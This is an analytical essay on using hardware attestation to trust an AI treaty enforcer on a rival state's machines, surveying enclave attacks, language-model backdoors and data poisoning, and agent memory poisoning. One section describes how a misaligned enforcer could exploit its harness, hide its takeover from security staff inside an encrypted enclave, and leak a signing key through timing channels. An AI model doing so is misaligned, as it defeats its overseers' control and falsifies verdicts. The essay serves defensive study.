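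It is unclear how far this carries over to E, which is a language model with many layers rather than a classifier with one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that later work reached a class of language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a very demanding technique for scrambling programs. It also presents its own backdoor for deep networks, which it claims no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power. Both results are proofs that such backdoors can exist, and neither was demonstrated on a model of E's size. Still, B can no longer argue that a thorough enough inspection would find a backdoor if E had one.

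Many attacks on language models work only by mislabelling some of the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attack can't install a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn, because training the model on those examples is itself a way of learning the rule. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, simple secret triggers could be installed and recovered, but a cryptographically hard one could be neither installed nor recovered.

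This would reassure B if it feared that an outsider had slipped bad examples into the data. It helps much less against A, which could write to the weights directly or rig the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem also concerns a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and B doesn't know whether a trigger exists.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*. A saboteur who rigged the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the program almost never sees that pair. Repeating this with fresh random numbers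 and taking the majority answer makes errors rare.

Their proofs extend this to models for which the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody has found such a pattern for deciding whether logs show a breach, so B can't split a log into random pieces and combine the results into a verdict. The enclave could use a cruder method, rewriting each log in a fixed format and rounding the readings before E sees them. This leaves A less room to hide a trigger, but the rounding could also remove evidence of a breach.

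### The same weights in a different system

Even if B were sure of E's weights, the weights alone don't determine what E does. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) treats an agent's conduct as depending on five things: the weights, the current input, the environment (such as the documents the agent retrieves), its memory, and the harness (the surrounding program with its tools and permissions). A hidden conditional rule can be in the weights, the memory, or the harness, so testing a model in a chat window can't certify the same model inside a different harness.

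B can have the enclave measure the harness and E's standing instructions as well as the weights, but the other inputs change constantly. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject instructions into an agent's prompt or abuse its tools without changing the model.

Memory is the hardest of these to deal with. Suppose E keeps notes from one case to the next. In January, A puts a sentence in a log that leads E to write "readings from hall 4 are faulty and can be ignored" in its notes. In June, A starts an illegal training run in hall 4. E's weights, instructions and program are identical to those B tested, and B's reports are valid throughout. The enclave could hash the notes, but the digest would change with every case, and B would have no reference value to compare it with.

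The simplest solution is a measured program that starts every case with an empty memory. E would then be closer to the system B tested, but it might miss a breach that A spreads thinly over several months. As a compromise, the program could carry forward only a fixed table of numbers, such as the total computing power each hall has used.

Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack in laboratories. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to August 2026, found no public record of anyone carrying out the complete sequence he describes, from a dormant rule planted in widely used agents to coordinated destruction. That is some comfort to a company choosing a coding assistant, but less to B, because A would have a strong motive, full control of the inputs and years to prepare.

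### What a fixed identity is worth

An advocate of attestation can accept all of this and reply that B would be even worse off without attestation, because B can't learn anything about A's machine from its own tests, probes and scans if A can secretly run something else there.

The reply is right, and a small calculation shows how much it gives B. Let *q* be the probability that the machine in A's data centre runs the system that B tested, *t* the probability that the tested system is fair, and *s* the probability that A's machine is fair if it runs something else. The overall probability that B is relying on a fair enforcer is

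*p* = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose B has tested E thoroughly enough to put *t* at 95%, and thinks a substitute would be fair only 10% of the time. Without attestation, B might put *q* at 60%, which makes *p* 61%. With attestation, *q* might rise to 99%, which raises *p* to 94%. If B needs *p* to be above 90%, as it does when the possible loss is nine times the gain, attestation makes an unacceptable arrangement acceptable.

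But if B's tests and inspections justify a *t* of only 80%, then *p* is 80% even when *q* is 100%. As long as a substitute is less likely to be fair than the tested system, *p* can't exceed *t*. Even a perfect report can only make B as confident in A's machine as it already is in its own copy of E.

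## How have false or misleading reports been obtained?

That calculation put *q* at 99%, which assumes A can almost never fake a report. With the same values for *t* and *s*, *p* stays above 90% only while *q* is above about 94%. So the arrangement fails if there is more than about a 6% chance that A is running something else despite a report that passes every check. Researchers have obtained such reports on commercial hardware by opening the server, attacking it with software and interfering with the connection. A owns the machine, the building and the network, so it has the access these attacks require.

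### An operator who can open the server

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, describes an attack on current Intel and AMD servers. A device placed between the memory and the processor records the encrypted data passing between them. The set-up cost under $1,000, using second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which an operator already has. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose blockchain company uses enclaves, puts it at about 15.

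The Intel machine was fully up to date, and Intel's checks gave it the highest status. The team extracted the key that Intel certifies for each machine, which is used to approve that machine's attestation keys. With it, they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked without running an enclave. According to the forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

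None of B's checks would catch this. The forged report would contain B's nonce, the certificates would lead to Intel's root key, and A could copy the measurements from B's own list. Intel could revoke the stolen key, but it would first have to learn which machine the key came from.

The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the actual work outside any enclave. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU. They did this to two applications, and one was a front end for a language model, which is close to E's situation.

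Two related attacks on older servers came out a few weeks earlier. WireTap, by an overlapping team, extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, also with less than $1,000 of equipment. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses, letting the attacker read and change the contents of SGX enclaves.

### Why encrypted memory can still leak

TEE.fail works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose E's program writes each verdict, either "complied" or "breached", to the same 16 bytes of memory. If A watches the wires, it sees one of only two encrypted patterns. Once it knows the verdict in one case, it can read every later verdict.

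In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) calls the scheme a codebook and acknowledges that a physical attacker who sees the encrypted data many times can build a dictionary for each location. A dictionary is useless against random data, because a 16-byte block can hold 2^128 values, but it is dangerous when a block can hold only a few. Software that signs with a secret key often handles the key in small pieces, each with few possible values.

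Intel's early SGX chips didn't have this weakness. Intel later gave up that protection, along with the digest tree, to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Encryption that never repeats itself requires storing something extra, such as a counter, for each piece of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for counters, which the processor would have to fetch along with the data.

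Intel can't fix existing chips with an update, because the encryption happens in circuits that microcode (the processor's updatable internal instructions) doesn't control. Programs can partly protect sensitive data by mixing random values into it. But Intel notes that doing this once only makes the dictionary bigger, and doing it on every write takes extra storage.

Protecting Intel's signing software in this way wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key from an application's enclave on Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to get a master key that the whole network shared. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone with access to the wiring.

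E's program signs its verdicts with a key of this kind. A could copy the key, leave E running unaltered, and sign "complied" itself. The verdict would be false even though the attestation report was accurate.

### Why the vendors call this out of scope

The table summarises what Intel says its current memory protection does.

| What an attacker might do to protected memory | Through software | With physical access |
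|---|---|---|
| Read it | Protected | Partly protected |
| Change it | Protected | Unprotected, or partly protected in an optional integrity mode |
| Put back an old copy | Protected | Unprotected |

"Partly protected" in the first row means that the encryption protects against someone who sees the encrypted data only once, for example by stealing the memory chips. The integrity mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which change where data goes, but it doesn't stop someone who only observes the encrypted data.

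Intel therefore declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, and noted that it had described these limits in 2021. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the newer attack. On the same day, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks.

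This makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer. The forum post says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and round-the-clock surveillance, so a stranger can't walk in and attach a device to a server. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. B likewise doesn't want to have to trust A, which employs the guards.

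The closest commercial parallel is a blockchain network that lets anyone with a valid attestation report run one of its machines. The operators are strangers who have physical access to the hardware and can make money by cheating. According to the forum post, every such network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards. Many now check that a machine belongs to a reputable provider, but this check can't reassure B when A is the provider.

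Meta said WhatsApp's service has extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes that the company didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD processors Meta uses.

### An operator who uses only software

An operator can also attack from the host's software, with no special equipment. The best example is BadAML, presented at a security conference in 2025. When a computer starts, its firmware gives the operating system ACPI tables that describe the hardware. These tables can include small programs, which the kernel runs with access to all of its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the tables often come from the host, so the host can run its own code inside the protected machine. If nothing measures the tables, the attestation report doesn't change.

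Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. Intel's TDX firmware can measure the tables, but according to the forum post, Google's cloud supplies them through an unmeasured channel and publishes no signed reference values for them. Trail of Bits found that the measurements for WhatsApp's service also left out the tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have set up a fake device to read the machine's memory.

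This is a case of incomplete measurement, and whoever builds the virtual machine can fix it. Because A and B know in advance which hardware E will use, they can write the tables themselves, put them in the measured image, and have the kernel ignore any that the host supplies.

Flaws in the processor's own protections are harder for B to deal with. In October 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, an attack on the table that SEV-SNP uses to track who owns each page of memory. The table is secure once it is in place, but the host could corrupt it while the security processor was setting it up. This let the researchers forge attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. BadRAM, an earlier attack on the same technology, needed brief access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment. AMD released firmware updates for both.

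B needs to know whether A has installed firmware updates. A SEV-SNP report includes the firmware version, but old firmware that A has compromised could report a newer version. AMD guards against this by deriving the chip's signing key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware version, and certifying the key for that version. A machine with old firmware doesn't have the key for a newer version. The verifier has to take the version from AMD's certificate, but Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's verifier used the version the firmware reported.

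Even a correct version check covers only flaws that AMD knows about, and new ones keep appearing. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists three more recent attacks on confidential computing, called Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked. A's intelligence services may also know of unpublished attacks.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

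A can mislead B without forging anything by passing off one machine's report as another's. Suppose A keeps an intact machine running E elsewhere and puts a tampered one where B expects E to be. B sends its nonce to the tampered machine, which forwards it to the intact one and returns the intact machine's report. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, but the report describes a different computer from the one B is talking to. The computer scientist Bryan Parno called this a cuckoo attack in 2008, and *PRA-TLS* (2026) warns that a verifier that checks only signatures and measurements may still be vulnerable to it.

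Engineers usually try to prevent this by tying the report to an encrypted connection. Most such connections use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying the two together. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and checked a condition that can be written roughly as

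client accepts report *e* with key *x*, and server issues *e* with key *y* ⇒ *x* = *y*

If an attacker sits in the middle, the two connections have different keys, so *x* and *y* differ and a sound design would reject the report. None of the seven designs met the condition for the key that protects the actual data.

The reason is that all seven designs send the report before the server's last message in the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on keys. The key for the actual data depends on every handshake message up to and including that one, so the report can't include anything derived from that key.

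How easy the attack is depends on the design. If the report contains only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward it, but if the report contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this second kind of attack on Cocos AI, a system for running AI on private data. The ways it lists to get the key include physical access and flaws that leak secrets through a processor's timing and other side effects. There was no patch when the entry came out in March 2026.

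Trail of Bits found that an attacker who stole a single report from WhatsApp's service could reuse it indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world. Meta fixed this by putting the connection's nonce in each report, which prevents reuse but not forwarding. Meta later specified a design that also includes the server's public key, but in September 2026 Sardar and colleagues still counted it as vulnerable, along with Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

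### The fix, and how far it helps B

*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) proposes sending the report after the handshake, when both ends have the final key, and including a value derived from that key. An attacker in the middle would then have a report with the wrong value. Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, but work on a formal proof was still under way in July 2026.

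Several developers have acted on the findings. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation, and a draft internet standard was withdrawn by its writers. In September Privasys, another developer, switched to attesting after the handshake. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing products, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one kind of protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself are still sound. Anjuna has a commercial interest in saying so, but the distinction is correct.

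E's program signs every verdict with a key that the report certifies. A rigged machine that forwards the honest machine's report therefore can't sign verdicts with that key unless A steals it, as TEE.fail suggests A could. B can limit the damage by requesting reports often and having the program generate a new key for each one, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

A could also guess a private key that was generated with too little randomness. Sardar and colleagues point out that the signed report can include a public key without showing how the software generated it or that nobody else has the private key. A flaw in some AMD processors made a hardware random number generator return values that weren't random enough while signalling success. E's program should therefore combine several sources of randomness, possibly including a secret number that B sends encrypted.

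Relays can also expose B's secrets. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes attacks in which the client's request reaches a receiver the attacker can read, while the genuine service still does the computing. If B sent secret test questions over such a connection, A could read them and train the next version of E on them. B would notice nothing if A returned honest scores.

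*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a weakness in two protocols, one of them Intel's, that replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who has the attestation key of any machine and can redirect network traffic can therefore impersonate the server. A third state that wanted the agreement to collapse could use this to send B false reports of breaches. To prevent this, B should also check that each report comes from one of the particular chips installed for E.

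Some failures come from mistakes in the verifier. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept AMD reports in which the field that ties a report to a connection was empty. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. B writes its own verifier, so it should test the verifier with many faulty reports and make sure that every one is rejected. It should also have the protocol formally analysed, because ordinary audits can miss design flaws. Sardar (2026) notes that an extensive audit by Trail of Bits missed the relay problem.

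Sardar and colleagues compare the relay flaw's severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for that ranking. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope. B faces an operator who can open the server, so TEE.fail is more serious for B than the relay flaw.

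### The AI system inside the enclave

In all of these attacks, the attacker is outside the enclave and the software inside is the victim. B also has to consider an attack by E from inside the enclave. E might be misaligned and good at finding security flaws, and enclaves were designed to keep the operator out, not to contain a skilled attacker.

This had become a practical concern by 2026, when leading AI companies disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Escaping a test environment is a different task from defeating a processor's memory protection, but E wouldn't need to defeat the hardware to mislead B.

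E acts only through the program around it. If that program has a bug in how it handles E's output, E might exploit the bug and take control. It could then sign verdicts that the program's rules would have blocked, keep notes from one case to the next, or change the record of what it had read. B's next report would still be valid, as it would after an attack through a log file, but this attack would come from E rather than an outsider.

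The enclave would also make such a takeover harder to notice. A's security staff could inspect an ordinary server's memory for suspicious activity, but encryption hides E's memory from them as well as from an attacker. In 2019, researchers at Graz University of Technology demonstrated a version of this problem with SGX, in which malicious code inside an enclave took over the ordinary program that had started it. Confidential virtual machines are safer in this respect because the hypervisor still limits what they can reach, much as it does for other virtual machines.

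E could also cooperate with A. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how hard it is to stop a program from deliberately leaking information, since even its running time can carry a message. If E obtained the signing key and could choose the minute within an hour when each verdict came out, each choice would carry log2(60), or about 5.9 bits, so E could leak a 256-bit key in 44 verdicts. A also controls the host and can observe the processor's load, so E could probably leak the key much faster by varying that load.

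The best defence is to keep the key away from E. One enclave could run E, and a second, much smaller one could hold the key, accept only "complied" or "breached", and sign the result at a fixed time. B would check a report from each. Taking over its own enclave would not give E access to the key or control over when the result is signed. E could still choose the wrong verdict, as it could without a takeover.

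E's enforcement powers need the same treatment. If E can order machines to shut down, a separate measured program should carry out the order, and only within limits that both states have written into that program's code. General-purpose tools, such as the ability to run commands or reach the internet, would give E many more ways to attack its surroundings.

B can read these small programs line by line but can't prove that they have no flaws, and E may be better than B's engineers at finding the ones that remain. Sardar and colleagues say that, for AI agents in general, a successful attestation should count as one input into governing an agent and doesn't show that the agent is still under effective control.

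## Who must still be trusted, and could rival states share a root of trust?

A state doesn't always have to attack a machine to get a false report. Several organisations could produce one with keys, factories and software they already control. The report would pass all of B's checks, because the checks rely on these organisations being honest.

### Who can produce a false report

The vendor can forge reports most easily. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or who can certify a new key, can produce valid reports for any measurements without having the chip. For example, someone at the vendor who agrees to help A could generate a key pair on an office computer and use the vendor's certifying key to sign a statement that the new key belongs to a genuine processor. A could then sign any report it likes.

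The vendor may also have copies of the secrets inside real chips. Intel explained in 2016 that it generates a secret for each SGX processor, burns it in at the factory and keeps a copy so that it can recognise the chip later. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly still keep such material, but calls the argument speculative.

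Vendors can guard against one corrupt employee by keeping these keys offline and requiring several people to use them. That doesn't help if a government instructs the company itself. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email provider, to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections, and the owner shut the service down. In 2016 another US court ordered Apple to write and sign special software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after it found another way to unlock the phone. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

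The main worry in the forum post is national security letters, which are US government demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The government issued over 11,000 in 2023. US law limits these letters to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so a demand for signing keys would probably need another legal basis. But any secret order would have the same effect on B, because the vendor couldn't warn B.

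A chip's designer could add a hidden command that makes the chip sign whatever measurement it receives, but only after someone enters a secret 128-bit code. Testers would never guess the code. The factory could add the same command without telling the designers. In either case, the signed statement would be false even though the key and certificate were genuine.

### The compiler argument and its answer

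The makers of software tools could also mislead B, through the kind of rigged compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984. He explained how to keep the backdoor out of the source code:

1. Rig a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary.
2. Add a second rule, so that when the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
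3. Compile this rigged version, then delete both rules from the source.

In E's case, the first rule could target the program that signs verdicts.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Let *S* be the compiler's source code and *C* the suspect binary, which its makers say they produced by compiling *S* with itself. B takes an unrelated compiler *T* and does two compilations:

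*X* = *S* compiled with *T*

*Y* = *S* compiled with *X*

*X* will differ from *C* because *T* translates code in its own way. But *X* should behave as *S* specifies, so when B uses it to compile *S* again, the result, *Y*, should match *C* bit for bit. If it does, *C* contains nothing that isn't in *S*. Otherwise, B has to find out why, and the reason may be harmless.

*T* only has to be free of a trick aimed at *S*, and an old or obscure compiler is unlikely to contain one. A and B can each choose their own *T*. They still have to read *S*, because the method only shows that the binary matches the source.

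Chip design has no equally simple check. Design programs turn a description of a circuit into a layout of billions of transistors, and two untampered programs produce different layouts from the same description. Engineers can check that a layout computes the same function as the description, but that check relies on more software, and a factory still has to make the chip from the layout.

### When the vendors sit in one bloc

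Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in the United States. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. How much harm such reliance could do depends on which state's machine the attestation report describes.

If the vendors are in A's bloc, A can have one of them certify a false key. B will then receive perfect reports that the enforcer is running when it isn't, so B's tests of E will be of very little use.

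If the vendors are in B's bloc, B has no reason to forge a report that A is complying, since B would only be fooling itself. But B could forge a report of a breach and show it to third countries, or have the chip's designers hide a way to read A's logs. A can limit the risk to its logs because it controls the building and can restrict what leaves it. It can do little about forged reports except keep its own signed record of every report and let inspectors compare that record with B's.

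These positions are reversed for the copy of E on B's soil, which checks B. So if all the vendors are in one bloc, the state outside it has to rely on its rival's industry for at least one of the two machines.

Choosing a vendor in a neutral country may not solve the trust problem between rival states. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments for decades. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines.

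### Open designs

One remedy is to publish the design so that both states can study it. OpenTitan is an open design for a root-of-trust chip, and some Chromebooks already use a version of it. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into larger data-centre chips.

A and B could review every part of such a design, but they would still have to trust two things. The root of trust is only a small part of the machine. It would sign measurements correctly, but a closed processor around it would handle memory encryption and isolation, and a backdoor in that processor could let A change E after launch.

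The factory could also make something other than the published design. B can check software by rebuilding it and comparing digests, but it can't check a chip this way. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using programmable chips, whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. Their more uniform structure makes them easier to inspect. The two states could also pick at random among many equivalent configurations, so the factory couldn't know in advance where to put a backdoor.

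### Taking sampled chips apart

Inspectors can compare physical chips with the published design by dissolving the packaging and imaging the layers, which destroys the chip. So they have to work from a sample. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose extensive tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be

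1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Sampling is useful against a state that needs thousands of rigged chips to hide a large training run. But A needs to rig only the chip in E's machine, which has a 0.1% chance of being sampled.

Because E needs so few chips, the states can destroy nearly all the chips they buy in order to inspect them. They could buy 100 processors, choose two by lottery for E and take the other 98 apart. If A had rigged one chip, it would end up in E's machine 2% of the time. If A had rigged two, both would escape inspection about once in 5,000 lotteries. With three or more, inspectors would be certain to open at least one rigged chip. Neither state should control the lottery, so they could combine secret random numbers to run it, as they would for E's training seed.

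This only works if inspectors can recognise a rigged chip. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could weaken a random number generator by changing only the trace impurities in some of its transistors, so the wiring still looked as designed. A year later another group showed how to detect such changes with more demanding microscopy. But if the backdoor is in the approved design, all 100 chips will contain it and still match the design.

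### Keys that the vendor doesn't know

Two techniques reduce the vendor's power over keys. The first adds secrets after the chip leaves the factory. According to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, one of the keys in a Caliptra device depends on both the factory secret and random bits that the operator can burn in on delivery. Someone who steals only the factory secret can't work out this key.

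In E's case the operator is A, so B shouldn't let A choose these bits alone. Both states could feed random bits into the chip at a joint ceremony, where B's engineers could record the resulting public key. B would then accept only reports that verify under that key, so it would no longer need the vendor's certificate and couldn't be fooled by a certificate for another key. But B would still depend on the chip to mix in the random bits as designed and not reveal the secret key.

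The other technique uses a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a key from tiny differences between chips. For example, some memory cells settle on 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the value each cell tends to take depends on variations that the factory can't control. The chip reads thousands of cells, corrects the few that change from one start to the next and turns the pattern into a key. Nobody has to generate the key at the factory or store a copy.

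Petrie and Aarne point out that the chip has to read out the pattern each time it recreates the key, and an attacker with fine probes might capture it then. They suggest building the PUF into the enclosure around the chip, for instance as a conductive mesh, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. A dishonest designer could replace the random cells with a circuit that computes a random-looking pattern from a secret formula, so B still has to trust the design. B also has to know which public key belongs to which chip.

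### Vouching for who has the machine

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show who has the chip. According to a forum post, anyone could boot Google's published firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

Intel's remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine, identified by a number in its attestation evidence, belongs to a named owner. Resetting the machine to its factory state gives it a new number, so the old endorsement no longer applies. An honest owner who suspects that keys were stolen can therefore reset the machine and have it endorsed again. According to the forum post, the tools weren't yet available and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's technology.

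An endorsement signed by A would be useless to B, which already knows that A has the machine. If A extracted the key from the endorsed machine itself, reports forged with it would carry the correct number. However, *Intel POE CoRIM Profile* (2026) allows someone other than the owner to sign the endorsement. Inspectors from both states could sign it after seeing the machine installed and sealed, and refuse to renew it if they later found a broken seal.

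Proof of Cloud, a project backed by several blockchain companies, already uses human witnesses to check in person that a particular chip is under a particular provider's control. According to the forum post, the project also plans a cryptographic check and continuous monitoring, but neither is in operation. Checking chips one by one doesn't scale to an open network, though it would be easy for the few chips that run E. But a visit only shows who had the chip that day, and A could attach a device to the memory wiring the next day.

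### Hardware that both sides design

The most ambitious proposal is to create a purpose-built shared root of trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to inspect AI work because major powers have no third party they would all trust to do it. In the proposed system, FlexHEG, each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small open-source chip that sees all the data going in and out. This processor would sign claims about the work without revealing the details. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip.

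Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to get a design that rivals accept. The fastest is to review an existing one, with its makers justifying each choice to the other side's experts. Suspicion might remain, and they give as examples two US encryption standards that people have speculated the National Security Agency (NSA) weakened. DES, from the 1970s, contained unexplained tables of numbers. Cryptographers later found that the tables strengthened DES against an attack that wasn't publicly known when it was designed, although its key was short. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, used constants that could let whoever chose them predict its output, and most experts now believe that the NSA chose them for this purpose. Outsiders couldn't have told from the numbers alone that those in DES strengthened it and those in Dual_EC_DRBG probably weakened it.

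Two states might therefore prefer to design the hardware together from the start. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. To protect the part that compares the outputs, the blocs could put one's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might double the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

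The enclosure is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and believe that a state could probably break the best enclosures available. But they note that an enclosure can be any size, up to a whole data centre. E's enclosure could be a locked room in A's data centre, with cameras and guards from both states, so that A would have to get past B's guards as well as the seals. B would then be trusting its own guards to stay honest and alert, a problem governments have long experience of managing.

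### Several vendors at once

The states could also use existing chips from several vendors. Suppose three machines with different roots of trust each run E on the same logs, and B accepts a verdict only if all three sign it. Suppose also that A has a 10% chance of being able to make any one root lie, and that the three chances are independent. A can forge a verdict only if it controls all three roots, which has a probability of

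0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Secrets are a different matter. All three machines read A's logs, so one bad machine is enough to leak them. The chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271

| Arrangement | Chance that A can forge a verdict | Chance that the logs leak |
|---|---|---|
| One root | 10% | 10% |
| Three roots, any two must agree | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Three roots, all must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

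So each extra vendor makes the results more reliable for B but A's secrets less safe. The forum post makes the same point about adding independent operators to any network. A could split each log into encrypted shares so that no machine saw all of it, but running a large model on shares is far too slow. More practically, A could control the network so that a bad machine can send out only a signed verdict.

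Unanimity also makes sabotage easier, because one faulty root can stop E from delivering any verdict. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for guarantee processors and suggest majority voting among three. If two votes out of three are enough, a single saboteur can't stop E, but A needs to control only two roots to forge a verdict.

The 0.1% also depends on the three roots failing independently, and they probably wouldn't. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD servers because both encrypt memory deterministically. AMD and NVIDIA use the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for their leading chips, and all three big American vendors are subject to the same government. Adding a Chinese vendor would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Hygon, for example, based its server processors on a design licensed from AMD. If all three machines are in A's building, A can also physically open all of them.

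To include this, let *c* be the probability of a shared cause that breaks all three roots at once, such as a common flaw or a secret government order. Let *r* be the probability that a root fails for its own reasons when there is no shared cause. Then

Pr(all three fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*³

Suppose each root fails 10% of the time overall, but half of that comes from the shared cause. Then *c* is 0.05, *r* is about 0.053, and all three fail with a probability of about 0.050, which is about 50 times the earlier figure. Even if *c* is only 0.01, the probability is about 0.011, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Adding a fourth or fifth vendor with the same weakness would barely lower it.

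In the earlier example, B needed to be about 94% sure that A's machine was running E. If A would cheat whenever it could, one root gives B only 90% confidence, which is too low, while three independent roots give 99.9%. If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause compromises all three, B's confidence drops to 95%, which is just enough. At 6%, it falls slightly short. B should therefore look for roots with different designers, factories and governments, even if each is somewhat weaker alone.

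### How studies rate enclaves for treaties

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection is currently deployable. Attestation built on commercial enclaves is "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Attestation that could withstand a state with physical access is one step lower, at "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as plausible but without working prototypes. Enclaves that attest to work on AI chips, at the standard governance would need, get the same rating. The mechanisms that a multilateral treaty most needs are generally the least mature.

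One reason for the low rating is that confidential computing doesn't yet cover several GPUs together, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have made this partly out of date. The ratings are also one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that classified projects may be further ahead.

Ansari argues that hardware for a treaty should be tamper-evident, like the seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but needn't be tamper-proof. A state that attacks its own chips would then leave traces for inspectors to find. States can break individual chips, but breaking thousands would be implausibly expensive, so Ansari considers a backdoor in a whole production run the greater danger. That is reasonable for a cap on training, where cheating takes many chips, but less reassuring for E, because A needs to break only one machine, or three. However, Ansari estimates that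 the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to become widespread, and at least four of those years are for spreading them across the world's chips, which E's few machines wouldn't have to wait for.

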